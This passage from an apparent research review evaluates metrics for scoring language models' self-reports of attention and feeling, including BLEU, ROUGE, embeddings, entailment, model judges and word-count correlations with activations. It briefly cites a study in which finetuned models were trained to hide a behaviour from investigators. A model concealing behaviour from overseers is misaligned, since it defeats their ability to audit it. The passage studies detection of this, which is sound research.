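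BLEU also rewards word order, but this reference text is a list of words sorted by attention, not fluent English, so matching its sequences doesn't make a report more accurate. Papineni and colleagues found that single words best predicted whether a translation had the right content, while longer sequences better predicted whether it read fluently. Report C gets its BLEU-2 score only because "insulin" and "forgot" happen to be neighbours in the ranking. "Patient" and "collapsed" have equal weights, so the researcher could list either one first. The report "I focused on how the patient collapsed" scores 0.22 if "patient" comes first and 0 if "collapsed" does.

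Writing the reference in the order of the original sentence would avoid arbitrary ties, but it would also increase the reward for copying. A model that repeats the whole sentence about the nurse already gets a coverage of 1, a weighted coverage of 0.95 and a BLEU-2 of 0.23. These scores are higher than those of any of the three reports, although a copy contains no information about what the model focused on.

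Extra words never lower coverage, so it favours long reports. BLEU penalises short ones, which makes sense for translations because a translation much shorter than its reference has probably left something out. A short report of focus can still be correct. The answer "Insulin" names the most attended word, but its brevity penalty of $e^{-5}$ gives it a BLEU-1 of 0.007. Both words of "Insulin forgot" appear in the reference, in the same order and side by side, but its BLEU-2 is 0.14, lower than the denial's.

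Finally, small technical choices can change a BLEU score. Post found differences of up to 1.8 points out of 100 between common ways of computing BLEU for the same translations, mainly because researchers had split and normalised the reference texts differently. The effect can be much larger for a single sentence. If commas count as tokens, "insulin" and "forgot" are no longer adjacent in report C, and its BLEU-2 falls from 0.20 to 0. If the researcher also puts commas between the words of the reference, the score rises to 0.27. Post recommends that researchers let a standard tool process the reference and publish their settings. This would make scores for self-reports comparable, but it wouldn't make them more valid.

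### What smoothing, stemming and ROUGE repair

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole collections of text. It adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing, so a sentence without a matching four-word sequence lowers the score only slightly. On a set of 50 Chinese sentences, each translated by three machines and two people, BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the judgements of native English speakers. But a self-report is often a single sentence, and single sentences often score zero because they have no matching four-word sequence. The documentation of NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, describes this behaviour as harsh and includes smoothing functions to avoid it.

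Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive values. One common method adds 1 to both the number of matches and the total for each sequence length above one word. This gives report B a BLEU-4 of 0.16 and report C 0.19. Report A stays at 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Smoothing distinguishes between poor matches, but the denial still scores highest and the best description lowest. Adding up the matches over hundreds of reports also removes most zeros, but it produces a single score for the model and can't show which reports were accurate.

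Stemming reduces words to their stems before comparing them, so "collapsing" in a report matches "collapsed" in the reference. It usually fails with irregular forms such as "forget" and "forgot", and it can't connect "medication" with "insulin". A list of synonyms might not connect that pair either, because insulin is a type of medication rather than a synonym for it.

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of measures for evaluating summaries. They emphasise how much of the reference a text contains. The simplest, ROUGE-1, equals unweighted coverage when each reference word occurs only once. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing other words in between. It therefore depends less on which words are next to each other, and the version that balances precision against recall also limits the advantage of long reports. But report A still gets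 0, report B 0.27 and report C 0.40, while a copy of the original sentence gets 0.47.

### Evidence from descriptions of human gaze

The closest published evidence comes from research on where people look. An eye tracker records a person's focus independently of anyone's words, as attention weights do for a model. Several studies have compared eye-tracking recordings with written descriptions, but none of them had a model describe its own attention.

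*Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* (Hamid, Akbar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could describe what a driver was looking at. The researchers selected moments from dashcam videos when the driver's gaze shifted a lot. GPT-4o drafted a description of each shift, and experts corrected it to produce the reference text. The researchers then tested LLaVA, a model that processes images and text, on 81 new cases under three conditions: with no examples, with a few examples in the prompt, and after training on 80 of the corrected descriptions. They scored its descriptions with ROUGE-L and METEOR, which also matches stems and synonyms. A separate score measured whether the model named the same road object as the reference. Two experts, who did not know which version produced each text, rated 30 of the cases from 1 to 5.

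| LLaVA version in Hamid and colleagues | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Same object (F1) | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.171 | 0.302 | 0.18 | 1.25 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.336 | 0.397 | 0.29 | 2.83 |
| After training | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.51 | 3.27 |

All four measures rank the versions in the same order, which is some support for using word overlap to compare models, but the sizes of the improvements differ. Examples in the prompt raised the expert rating by 1.58 points and ROUGE-L by 0.17. Training raised the rating by only another 0.44 but ROUGE-L by 0.24. Training may have taught the model the style of the reference descriptions as well as where drivers look, and both would raise ROUGE-L. Hamid and colleagues included the expert ratings because a description can share words with the reference and still miss the object the driver was looking at, or use different words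 and identify it correctly.

Synonyms are a large problem even for simple scenes. Tavakoli, Shetty and colleagues (2017), in *Paying Attention to Descriptions Generated by Image Captioning Models*, combined gaze recordings for 1,000 images with 50 written sentences per image and hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The objects fell into 222 classes, and people used an average of 4.76 terms for each class, with a maximum of 114. A person could be a "boy", a "girl" or a "man". The researchers therefore had to link nouns to objects before they could compare anything. Software suggested the 200 most similar nouns for each class, and a person checked them.

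Even with these links, viewers had looked at a described object only 60% of the time, and descriptions mentioned only 30% of the objects viewers had looked at. The gaze recordings came from a separate session in which people viewed the images freely, so these figures don't measure how well people report their own focus. But they suggest that a description can be good without listing everything that drew attention. In one example, the human caption named a general concept and none of the objects viewers had looked at, much as report A does.

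Tavakoli and colleagues also compared four captioning systems. The systems' BLEU-4 scores, computed against the human captions, ranged from 0.323 to 0.430. To measure agreement with gaze, they turned each caption into a map of the objects it named and tested how well the map predicted where people had looked. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test. The systems scored between 0.664 and 0.671, and human captions scored 0.681. The two systems with the higher BLEU scores also agreed slightly better with gaze, but a large difference in BLEU corresponded to only a very small difference in agreement with gaze.

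They also found that the objects people mentioned early in a sentence had, on average, attracted more gaze than those they mentioned later. If models' reports follow the same pattern, a researcher could correlate the order of words in a report with the attention weights on those words. BLEU does not measure this relationship because it only checks for matching sequences of neighbouring words.

Overlap scores also depend on the quality of the reference text, and they can't show that another text is better than the reference. In *GazeLLM*, Rekimoto (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write instructions from videos of tasks such as making an omelette or repairing a bicycle. The model saw the full picture in one condition and only a tenth of the pixels in the others, taken from around the point where the person was looking or from the centre. With the full-video text as the reference, the gaze-centred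 version scored higher than the centre version on BLEU and ROUGE-L for every task. The full-video text had a perfect score by definition, yet 25 human raters gave the gaze-centred version the highest average rating in five of the six tasks, although its overall advantage over the full video was not statistically significant.

### Reports of feeling have no reference text

For a report of focus, the researcher can build a reference from words in the input. The input contains no such words for a report like "I feel uneasy", so the researcher would have to write the reference. Suppose the reference is "I feel uneasy" and the activations do show unease. The report "I feel on edge" would then get a BLEU-2 of 0.41, while the wrong report "I feel happy" would get 0.58, because both share only the words "I feel" with the reference and the wrong report is shorter. Coverage has the same problem, since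 the researcher would have to decide which words count as reports of unease.

### Word lists and screening

Word overlap works much better if the model has to answer with a fixed number of words from the input. The model then can't paraphrase, deny or copy the whole sentence, and a long answer has no advantage. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) uses a similar prompt but doesn't fix the number of words. It asks for the most important words in a paragraph, without which nobody could determine the sentiment. The researchers then black out those words and check whether the model can still classify the text. Randl and colleagues asked for as many phrases as human annotators had marked, which kept the lengths comparable.

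A fixed length also makes coverage easier to interpret. In the nurse example, the best possible list of three words has a weighted coverage of 0.65 and the worst has 0.30. Three words drawn at random from the six in the reference would average 0.475, so the list "insulin, nurse, patient", which scores 0.55, is only slightly better than chance.

The format solves only the matching problem. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* asked models to score every word or field in a pair of records, without telling them how to work out the scores. When asked how they had done it, different models described largely inconsistent procedures.

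For free text, overlap is useful for deciding which reports a person should read, and it takes very little compute even for thousands of reports. A high BLEU-4 score against the prompt, rather than against the attention ranking, would reveal copying, and a grammar parser could mark negations. Reports with no shared words should also go to a reader, since they may be wrong or may be paraphrases. In the invented example, reports A and C would go to a reader. Report B would remain, and its weighted coverage of 0.30, the lowest possible for three of the reference words, correctly indicates a poor description.

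## Scoring by meaning: embeddings, entailment and model judges

Four methods compare a report with a reference by meaning instead of wording: embedding similarity, natural language inference, a closed set of categories, and a language model as judge. They work best when the reference is in ordinary language, so the researcher first has to turn the ranking of tokens into a description. For the nurse sentence, this could be "The model attended mostly to the forgotten insulin and the patient's collapse". Of the three reports to compare with it, A mentions the missed diabetes medication and its consequence, B names the nurse, the patient and noon, and C denies attending to "insulin", "forgot" or "collapsed".

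### Embedding similarity

An encoder is a model trained to represent texts as vectors. It converts the report into a vector *u* and the reference into a vector *v*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 usually means the texts are unrelated. Report A would now get credit, because "medication" and "insulin" occur in similar contexts. But B would also get some credit because it describes the same scene, and C might well score highest because it repeats the reference's key words.

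Encoders can give words with opposite meanings similar vectors because they learn what words mean from the surrounding text. People feel calm or anxious about the same exams and operations, so "calm" and "anxious" appear in similar contexts. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) adds that words with opposite meanings appear together more often than chance, which also brings their vectors closer. A sentence and its negation can have similar vectors too. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have a high cosine similarity.

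Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, measured the problem in eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026, using sentences from film reviews. The average cosine similarity was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher for pairs with the same sentiment than for pairs with opposite sentiment. Yet a probe trained on the same vectors could tell positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy, so the vectors do contain the sentiment. In the encoders where Moghadasi measured it, the direction that separates positive from negative accounted for only 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation between sentences. Cosine similarity depends on all directions together, so the topic easily outweighs the sentiment.

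For six categories of emotion, the difference was 0.009 to 0.017 in the three encoders Moghadasi tested. These differences are hard to judge by size alone, because their scale depends on how close together an encoder places all texts. Even news topics reached only 0.020 to 0.080. He raised the difference for sentiment to as much as 0.512 by training a small additional network on 4,000 labelled sentences. The resulting vectors were much worse at measuring general similarity, so a researcher would need one measure for reports of feeling and another for reports of focus.

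Cosine similarity can also depend more on wording than on meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a software check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags it if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

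This is partly because reversing a sentence's meaning often takes one word, while paraphrasing it replaces nearly all of them. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine encoder set-ups distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. A good encoder can therefore detect a reversal, but only when the wording is controlled, which it isn't in a free self-report.

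Finally, a report can be so vague that it fits almost any text on the topic. "I was focused on a medical situation" would be fairly close to the references for the nurse sentence and many other hospital stories. For this reason, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* warns that similarity scores reward paraphrases of the topic.

### Thinking traces beside attention maps

In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) used embeddings on text that a model wrote about where to look. Zhang gave 4,887 photographs to two models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. The models had to search for an object, such as a bottle, in one condition and view the scene for a later memory test in the other. Qwen also wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

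Zhang embedded the sentences of this reasoning for photographs that did not contain the object and compared them with the object's name and with seven terms for visual prominence, such as "striking". He first deleted the object's name from the sentences so that repeating it would not raise the score. The reasoning was closer to the object's name when Qwen was searching and closer to the prominence terms when it was viewing freely, with average cosine differences of about 0.035 and 0.056 respectively. These differences are small but very reliable, because each photograph contributed around 600 sentences per condition.

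Zhang separately mapped the models' attention weights over the image and compared the maps with where people had looked. The maps resembled human gaze more closely when the model and the people had the same task, though the match was weaker than for the locations the models named in their answers.

Both analyses show an effect of the task, but neither compares the reasoning with the attention map for the same photograph. The instruction to find a bottle could change the reasoning and the attention separately. A coherence score would need a further step, such as locating the objects Qwen mentions and testing whether they received more attention than other objects in the same image.

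### Natural language inference

A natural language inference model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). With the reference as the premise, the model should label C a contradiction, which is a clear improvement on embeddings. It should label A as entailed if it has learned that insulin is a diabetes medication and treats the collapse as the consequence. It would probably label B neutral or a contradiction, depending on how strictly it interprets "mostly".

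If the score only checks whether the reference entails the report, the vague report "I was focused on a medical situation" gets full credit. If the report must also entail the reference, the vague report fails, but so does a correct report that leaves out a detail. Entailment also has no natural way to express that "insulin" received 30% of the attention and "noon" 5%.

De Lima Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, compared three of these approaches on models' descriptions of themselves. He asked five open models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 21 questions about topics such as identity, memory and introspection. Each model answered every question ten times in separate conversations, which gave 1,050 answers at the standard temperature of 0.7. For each model and question, he compared all 45 pairs of answers by token overlap, by the cosine of their embeddings and by natural language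 inference.

To find out which measure was best, ten people rated 80 pairs for how consistently the model had described itself. The rank correlations with their average ratings were far apart:

| Measure in de Lima Prestes | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Token overlap | 0.07 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.08 |
| Absence of contradiction | 0.71 |
| Entailment | 0.80 |

Embeddings were hardly better than counting shared words, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Both de Lima Prestes and Zhang used MiniLM, a small encoder from 2021, which had the least accurate sentiment probe of the eleven encoders Moghadasi tested. A newer encoder might do better, although the newer ones Moghadasi tested did not separate opposite sentiments much more clearly.

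The measures also gave conflicting results when de Lima Prestes raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0. The average embedding similarity of StableLM Zephyr's answers fell from 0.85 to 0.69, but the share of answer pairs without a contradiction rose from 84% to 92%. The model often took on a different persona in each answer. Two unrelated personas don't necessarily contradict each other, so their answers can count as neutral and therefore as consistent.

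All of these scores compare reports with other reports, so they measure consistency, not accuracy. The study does not connect the answers to activations or attention weights. The result is still useful for choosing a measure, because comparing a report with a written reference is a similar task.

Entailment may not work as well on other texts. Frias tried a natural language inference model in place of the cosine check. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of rewrites but 0.53, close to guessing, on a set from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 rewrites, so the estimate is imprecise. It also contained subtle changes, such as "must" to "should" or a different quantity. The difference between the reports "slightly uneasy" and "very uneasy" is more like these changes than like the open contradiction between "I am only a program" and "I am self-aware".

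### A closed set of categories

To avoid comparing free texts, the researcher can also ask the model to choose from a fixed list. For the nurse sentence, the list might be medication, the patient's condition, staff, time and other. The researcher also converts the internal reference to a category, and the score is the share of correct choices. A model that would have written report A should choose medication or the patient's condition. Report B has no clear equivalent because it spreads over three categories, and the list doesn't include the denial in C. If software sorts existing free-text reports by topic instead, C may end up under medication and count as correct.

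Accuracy is misleading when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose medication is the right answer for 80% of texts and a model always chooses it. Its accuracy is 80%, although its answers contain no information about individual texts. Macro-F1 corrects for this by computing a score for each category and giving all categories the same weight. The score for one category is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

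where *P* is the share of the model's choices of that category that are right, and *R* is the share of the category's true cases that the model finds. For medication, *P* is 0.8 and *R* is 1, so the F1 is 0.89. It is 0 for the other four categories, and the macro-F1 is only 0.18. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses both accuracy and macro-F1 when it asks models what kind of thing in their processing has changed.

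The categories for feelings depend on the theory of emotion. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) describes three common schemes. Paul Ekman's has six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik's has eight, each with different levels of intensity. Other theories use continuous scales, mainly valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (low to high energy).

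Ekman's scheme has no category for "uneasy", so a researcher would probably count it as fear. Reports of mild unease and of terror would then get the same score. Feelings can also belong to several categories. In one word list based on Plutchik's emotions, which Ciani and colleagues used, 37.6% of the words were associated with more than one emotion.

### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the report, the reference and grading instructions, and returns a grade or a yes-or-no verdict. It can recognise paraphrases and negations, so it should grade A highest and C lowest if its instructions are to check which words the report identifies as the model's focus. But if its instructions are only to check whether the two texts are about the same topic, it may give C a good grade too.

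The judge's instructions can also deal with vague answers. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a judge to check descriptions of patterns in a model's activations. The judge grades a vague umbrella label 2 and an unrelated list 1, and it must not reward descriptions that cover only the topic of the whole sentence.

*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) tested a judge's grades in several ways. The researchers trained a small add-on that makes a finetuned model describe what it learned in finetuning, such as enthusiasm for a topic or how to translate from Gujarati to Marathi. These reports concern learned behaviour rather than a current state, but the researchers knew the correct answers because they had chosen the training data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

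A larger Gemini model gave exactly the same grade as the judge to 90.7% of the topic descriptions and 94.4% of the task descriptions. Two models from the same company may share mistakes, so the researchers also graded 100 answers of each kind by hand. They agreed with the judge on 97% of the topics and 96% of the tasks. Agreement fell to 89% on a third test, where the finetuned models had learned to hide a behaviour. The judge only answered yes or no on this test, and it could count an answer as a success if it pointed an investigator towards the right area, so the verdict measured usefulness more than accuracy.

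Boëlle and colleagues also replaced the judge with embedding similarity for the topics and tasks, rescaling the cosine to run from 1 to 5. Their new training method still beat the older one in every comparison, but the embedding scores missed a decline in the older method that the judge detected. When the test models had larger finetuning add-ons than those used in training, the judge's average grade for the older method's topic descriptions fell from 4.73 to between 4.57 and 4.64. The embedding score started at 4.77 and stayed between 4.76 and 4.79. Topics and tasks are also an easy case for embeddings, because a correct answer mostly depends on naming the right subject.

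### Errors in the reference description

All these methods require someone to describe the internal state in words first, or at least assign it to a category. If that description is wrong, a correct report gets a low score. For example, if a direction labelled "unease" really responds to worrying content in the text, even a perfect judge would mark a correct report of no unease as wrong.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, provide evidence that this matters in practice. They trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are directions in its activations that respond to particular kinds of text. They scored each description in two ways. A judge compared it with an existing label, and a simulator model predicted from the description alone where the feature would be active. The researchers then correlated the simulator's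 predictions with the real activations.

| Source of the description in Li and colleagues | Match with the label (judge) | Match with activations (simulator) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The existing labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

The trained model's descriptions predicted the activations slightly better than the labels did, yet the judge gave them only 76.2 because they differed from the labels. The two scores also ranked the middle rows in opposite orders. Copying the label of a similar feature may have scored well with the judge partly because the copy had the usual style of a label. The simulator also makes errors, but they differ from the judge's.

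A correct label can also be too general to identify a single feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The most common one, "plural nouns", described 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice between about seven equally likely features. A report that matches such a label perfectly may therefore describe a different internal state.

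### Shuffled pairs, human grades and separate scores

A raw similarity of 0.7 means little, because two unrelated self-reports may also reach 0.7 if both begin with "I was focusing on". A shuffled-pair baseline shows how much of the score comes from such general resemblance. *Neural Circuit Function Inference with LLMs* (2026) uses one to compare two sets of descriptions of brain cells. Applied to self-reports, the method compares report $r_i$ with its own reference $f_i$ and with the references for all other cases:

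$$\Delta_i = s(r_i, f_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(r_i, f_j)$$

Here *s* is the similarity score and *n* is the number of cases. If the reports contain specific information, $\Delta_i$ should usually be positive, and a paired statistical test can check whether it is.

A random mismatched reference is often too easy to beat, because a report about a hospital will be closer to any hospital reference than to one about football. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), which compares stories by different models, therefore pairs each story with stories written for the three most similar prompts. For self-reports, the best mismatches would come from texts on the same topic with different internal readings. Even these may not expose a denial like report C, which is closer to its own reference than to most others. The researcher should also add reversed references,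 such as "calm" where the activations indicate unease, and check that the report scores lower against them than against the original ones.

The baseline can also become the zero point of the scale. *A Novel FACS-Aligned Anatomical Text Description Paradigm for Fine-Grained Facial Behavior Synthesis* (2026) scores descriptions of faces this way, setting the lowest similarity among shuffled pairs to 0 and the highest among true pairs to 1. Averages would be safer than extremes, since a single odd pair could otherwise change every score.

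More than one person should grade a subset of the reports, whichever measure the researcher chooses. In de Lima Prestes's study, the reliability of a single person's ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.93 for the average of all ten people's ratings. The subset should include intermediate cases as well as obvious ones. The graders should not know which model or method produced a report. Boëlle and colleagues took this precaution for their hidden behaviours.

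For feelings, it also helps to score direction and intensity separately. "I feel slightly uneasy" has the right direction and the wrong intensity if the activations indicate strong unease, and a single similarity score can't show which part was wrong. Direction can be a category or the sign of the valence, while intensity needs a number. To compare such numbers, Ciani and colleagues use the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises differences in scale:

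$$\text{concordance} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(x,y)}{\text{var}(x)+\text{var}(y)+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

Here *x* and *y* are the two sets of numbers, cov is their covariance, var is the variance of each set, and the bars mark the means. If the true intensities are 1, 2 and 3 and a model reports 2, 4 and 6, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance is only 0.36. Concordance is meaningful only if both sets use the same units, and a probe's output shares no natural unit with a rating out of 10.

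## Counting a model's own words against activation statistics

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) scores self-reports by correlating word counts with activation statistics, without using a written description of the internal state. In each of many runs, a model writes a long description of itself. The method counts certain words in that description and computes a statistic from the activations recorded while the model wrote it. If runs with more words like "loop" and "recursive" also have more repetitive activations, the words may track something inside the model.

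The researcher still has to decide which statistic a word should match. The score applies only to the whole set of runs, so it can't show whether the model was right in any one of them.

### The prompt, the words and the statistics

Dadfar asks the model what it is and tells it to examine itself in 1,000 numbered observations, called "pulls", within a single answer. In one line, Llama 3.1 70B describes "a gentle, rhythmic hum of internal processing". The prompt's framing affects the vocabulary a good deal. When Dadfar told the model that it was only matching statistical patterns, the density of introspective words fell from 13.84 to 10.50.

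Dadfar grouped such words into families. The loop family contains "loop", "recursive", "circular", "iteration" and "cyclical", and the surge family includes "surge", "intensify" and "spike". Llama's other families are shimmer, pulse and void. Qwen 2.5 32B has three different ones: mirror (which includes "reflect" and "reflection"), expand and resonance.

The activations come from layer 5 of Llama's 80 layers and layer 8 of Qwen. Dadfar computed six statistics for each Llama run, including these:

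- Lag-1 autocorrelation measures how similar the activations at neighbouring tokens are.
- Maximum norm is the length of the longest activation vector in the run.
- Norm variability is the standard deviation of those lengths, so it is high if the vectors are sometimes short and sometimes long.
- Spectral power measures how strongly the activations rise and fall in regular waves. Low-frequency power comes from slow waves that extend over many tokens.

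Autocorrelation is only a rough counterpart of "loop". Activations that drift slowly in one direction also have a high lag-1 autocorrelation, even if they never return to an earlier state. A cycle that repeats every 40 tokens would show up most clearly in a comparison of tokens 40 places apart.

### What the counts correlated with

Over 50 runs of Llama, the number of loop words correlated with autocorrelation at r = 0.44. If the two were unrelated, the probability of a correlation at least this strong would be 0.002 (the p-value). The word count accounts for about a fifth of the variation in autocorrelation (r² = 0.19). The correlation was 0.38 without outliers and 0.36 when Dadfar used ranks instead of raw values.

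As a control, Llama wrote 25 texts on five topics that involve loops, such as roller coasters, knitting and motorway interchanges. These texts contained 39 loop words on average, compared with 4.4 in the self-descriptions, but the correlation between loop-word count and autocorrelation was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the words track the activations only when the model is examining itself.

Surge words correlated with maximum norm at 0.44 in the self-descriptions and at 0.60 in descriptive texts about subjects such as ocean waves and financial markets. Dadfar therefore attributes this correlation to the words' meaning in any context and doesn't count it as introspective.

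Llama used shimmer words only when Dadfar steered it by adding a direction associated with self-examination to its activations. Across 70 pairs of runs, each with one steered and one unsteered run, the change in the number of shimmer words had a correlation of 0.36 with the change in norm variability, though in most pairs the number of shimmer words changed little or not at all.

Dadfar then repeated the procedure with Qwen:

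| Word family and statistic | Model | r in 50 self-descriptions | r in 25 descriptive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, lag-1 autocorrelation | Llama | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Surge, maximum norm | Llama | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Mirror, low-frequency power | Qwen | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Expand, low-frequency power | Qwen | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| Resonance, maximum norm | Qwen | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Qwen also used words like "loop", but the pairs Dadfar reports as significant for Qwen differ from Llama's. The Qwen experiment therefore replicates the general pattern but does not confirm the specific link between loop words and autocorrelation.

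### Is 0.44 different from 0.05?

The correlation for loop words is significant in the self-descriptions (p = 0.002) and not in the descriptive texts (p = 0.82), but this doesn't show that the two correlations differ. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists this inference and shows that two groups of 20 people can have practically the same correlation even though it is significant in only one of them. Andrew Gelman's *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) makes the same point about p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. If they come from two identical experiments, the results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

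Fisher's test compares two correlations directly. Di Plinio (2022), in *Testing the Magnitude of Correlations Across Experimental Conditions*, sets out the steps. The first is to transform each correlation so that its uncertainty depends almost entirely on the sample size:

$$f(r) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

This turns 0.44 into 0.472 and 0.05 into 0.050. The next step is to divide the difference by its standard error:

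$$z = \frac{f(r_1)-f(r_2)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3}+\frac{1}{n_2-3}}} = \frac{0.472-0.050}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{47}+\frac{1}{22}}} = \frac{0.422}{0.258} \approx 1.63$$

A *z* of 1.63 corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.10, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. For the rank correlations, 0.36 and 0.10, p is about 0.3.

The main weakness is the small number of descriptive texts. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from −0.35 to 0.44, so its upper end roughly equals the correlation in the self-descriptions. Dadfar calculates that 25 texts give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.53 or more. For a true correlation of 0.44, the chance is only about 60%.

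A p of 0.10 doesn't show that the two correlations are equal either. In Di Plinio's simulations, Fisher's test often missed real differences in small samples. If the true correlations were 0.44 and 0.05, the test would reach significance in only about 37% of experiments of this size.

The Qwen results are stronger. The same calculation gives a p of about 0.002 for both mirror and expand words, and 0.09 for resonance words. Without outliers, the expand correlation falls from 0.58 to 0.38, so it depends partly on a few extreme runs, while the mirror correlation falls only to 0.54. Qwen's mirror words are therefore the best evidence that self-descriptions differ from other texts, although "reflect" is such a common verb for self-examination that it may not describe any particular state.

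All these calculations treat the 25 descriptive texts as independent, although there are five on each topic. Makin and Orban de Xivry show that pooling distinct groups can create a correlation that isn't present within either group. This may have happened with the surge words, because texts about electrical surges had a higher average maximum norm (3.04) than texts about crowds (2.59). Differences between topics can also hide a correlation, so Dadfar's control would be more convincing if it compared texts within each topic.

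### Text length and the word "pull"

Longer texts contain more words of every kind, and some activation statistics also increase with length. Total spectral power adds up over the tokens, and a longer run has more chances to reach a high maximum norm. Singh and colleagues raise a similar concern about other introspection experiments, where labels derived from activations might reflect a superficial property such as sentence length.

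Dadfar's data show how large this effect can be. Qwen's resonance words correlated at 0.45 with spectral power at medium frequencies, but the correlation fell to −0.04 after Dadfar divided the power by the number of tokens. The correlations for mirror and expand words hardly changed, at 0.60 and 0.59, and those for common control words such as "the" fell below 0.13. Length probably doesn't explain the main Qwen results.

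For Llama's loop words, Dadfar didn't control for length directly. The usual method is a partial correlation, which estimates how two quantities would correlate if a third stayed constant:

$$r_{xy\cdot l} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xl}\,r_{yl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xl}^2)(1-r_{yl}^2)}}$$

Here *x* is the number of loop words, *y* the autocorrelation and *l* the length of the text. If length correlated with both at 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.13, compared with a raw correlation of 0.44. If length correlated with both at 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0.38.

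Dadfar argues against controlling for answer length on the grounds that a model that examines itself more deeply also writes more. If longer answers do result from deeper self-examination, controlling for length could remove a real effect. But a model may also write more because it follows the instruction to produce 1,000 observations more closely, or because it gets stuck repeating itself.

Dadfar also replies that the descriptive texts were much longer and contained more loop words, yet showed no correlation. But a correlation depends on how much the texts vary in length, and long texts can all be about equally long.

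The control words are better evidence. Dadfar tested ten of them against five statistics in the Llama runs, and 16 of the 50 correlations were significant, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Most of the significant ones involved spectral power, whose correlation with "the" reached 0.65. Correlations with autocorrelation were below 0.32 for every control word except "pull". If common words are a good indicator of length, length probably explains only part of the loop correlation.

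The exception matters because "pull" correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as the loop words did, at 0.44. Fisher's test can't compare these two correlations because they come from the same runs. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* evaluates tests that can, which also account for how strongly the two word counts correlate with each other. Dadfar doesn't report that correlation, but even if it were 0.9, the difference between 0.44 and 0.40 would have a p-value of about 0.5.

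Dadfar explains that "pull" comes from the method and is bound to track the course of the output. But this suggests another explanation for the loop words. Some runs may follow a more repetitive format, with more "pulls" and more similar activations at neighbouring tokens. The model might then write "loop" because its earlier lines look repetitive. That would be a correct observation about its text, but it wouldn't meet Lindsey's internality criterion, which excludes information the model gets from its own output.

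A correlation over whole runs could come from the text rather than from self-examination. Without steering, a language model's activations depend only on the text it has processed so far, so they would be practically the same whether the model wrote the self-description or read it after the same prompt. A useful test would be to present the self-description to the model as another system's work. If the correlation stayed the same, it would probably come from the text.

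### How many pairs could have matched

Five word families and six statistics make 30 pairs for Llama alone. If none of the pairs were truly related, about 1.5 would still be significant at the 0.05 level on average. The chance of at least one significant result would be 79% if the tests were independent.

Dadfar corrected for nine tests across both models, using a method that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and all nine remained significant. But the nine tests leave out at least two pairs that Dadfar examined and rejected: pulse words with low-frequency power and resonance words with medium-frequency power.

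Correcting for all 30 pairs weakens the loop result but doesn't clearly overturn it. The strict Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, raises the loop result's p-value from 0.002 to 0.06. The more lenient method that Dadfar used gives about 0.03, because the surge pair has an equally low p-value. The three Qwen pairs pass either correction easily because their original p-values are all below 0.0001.

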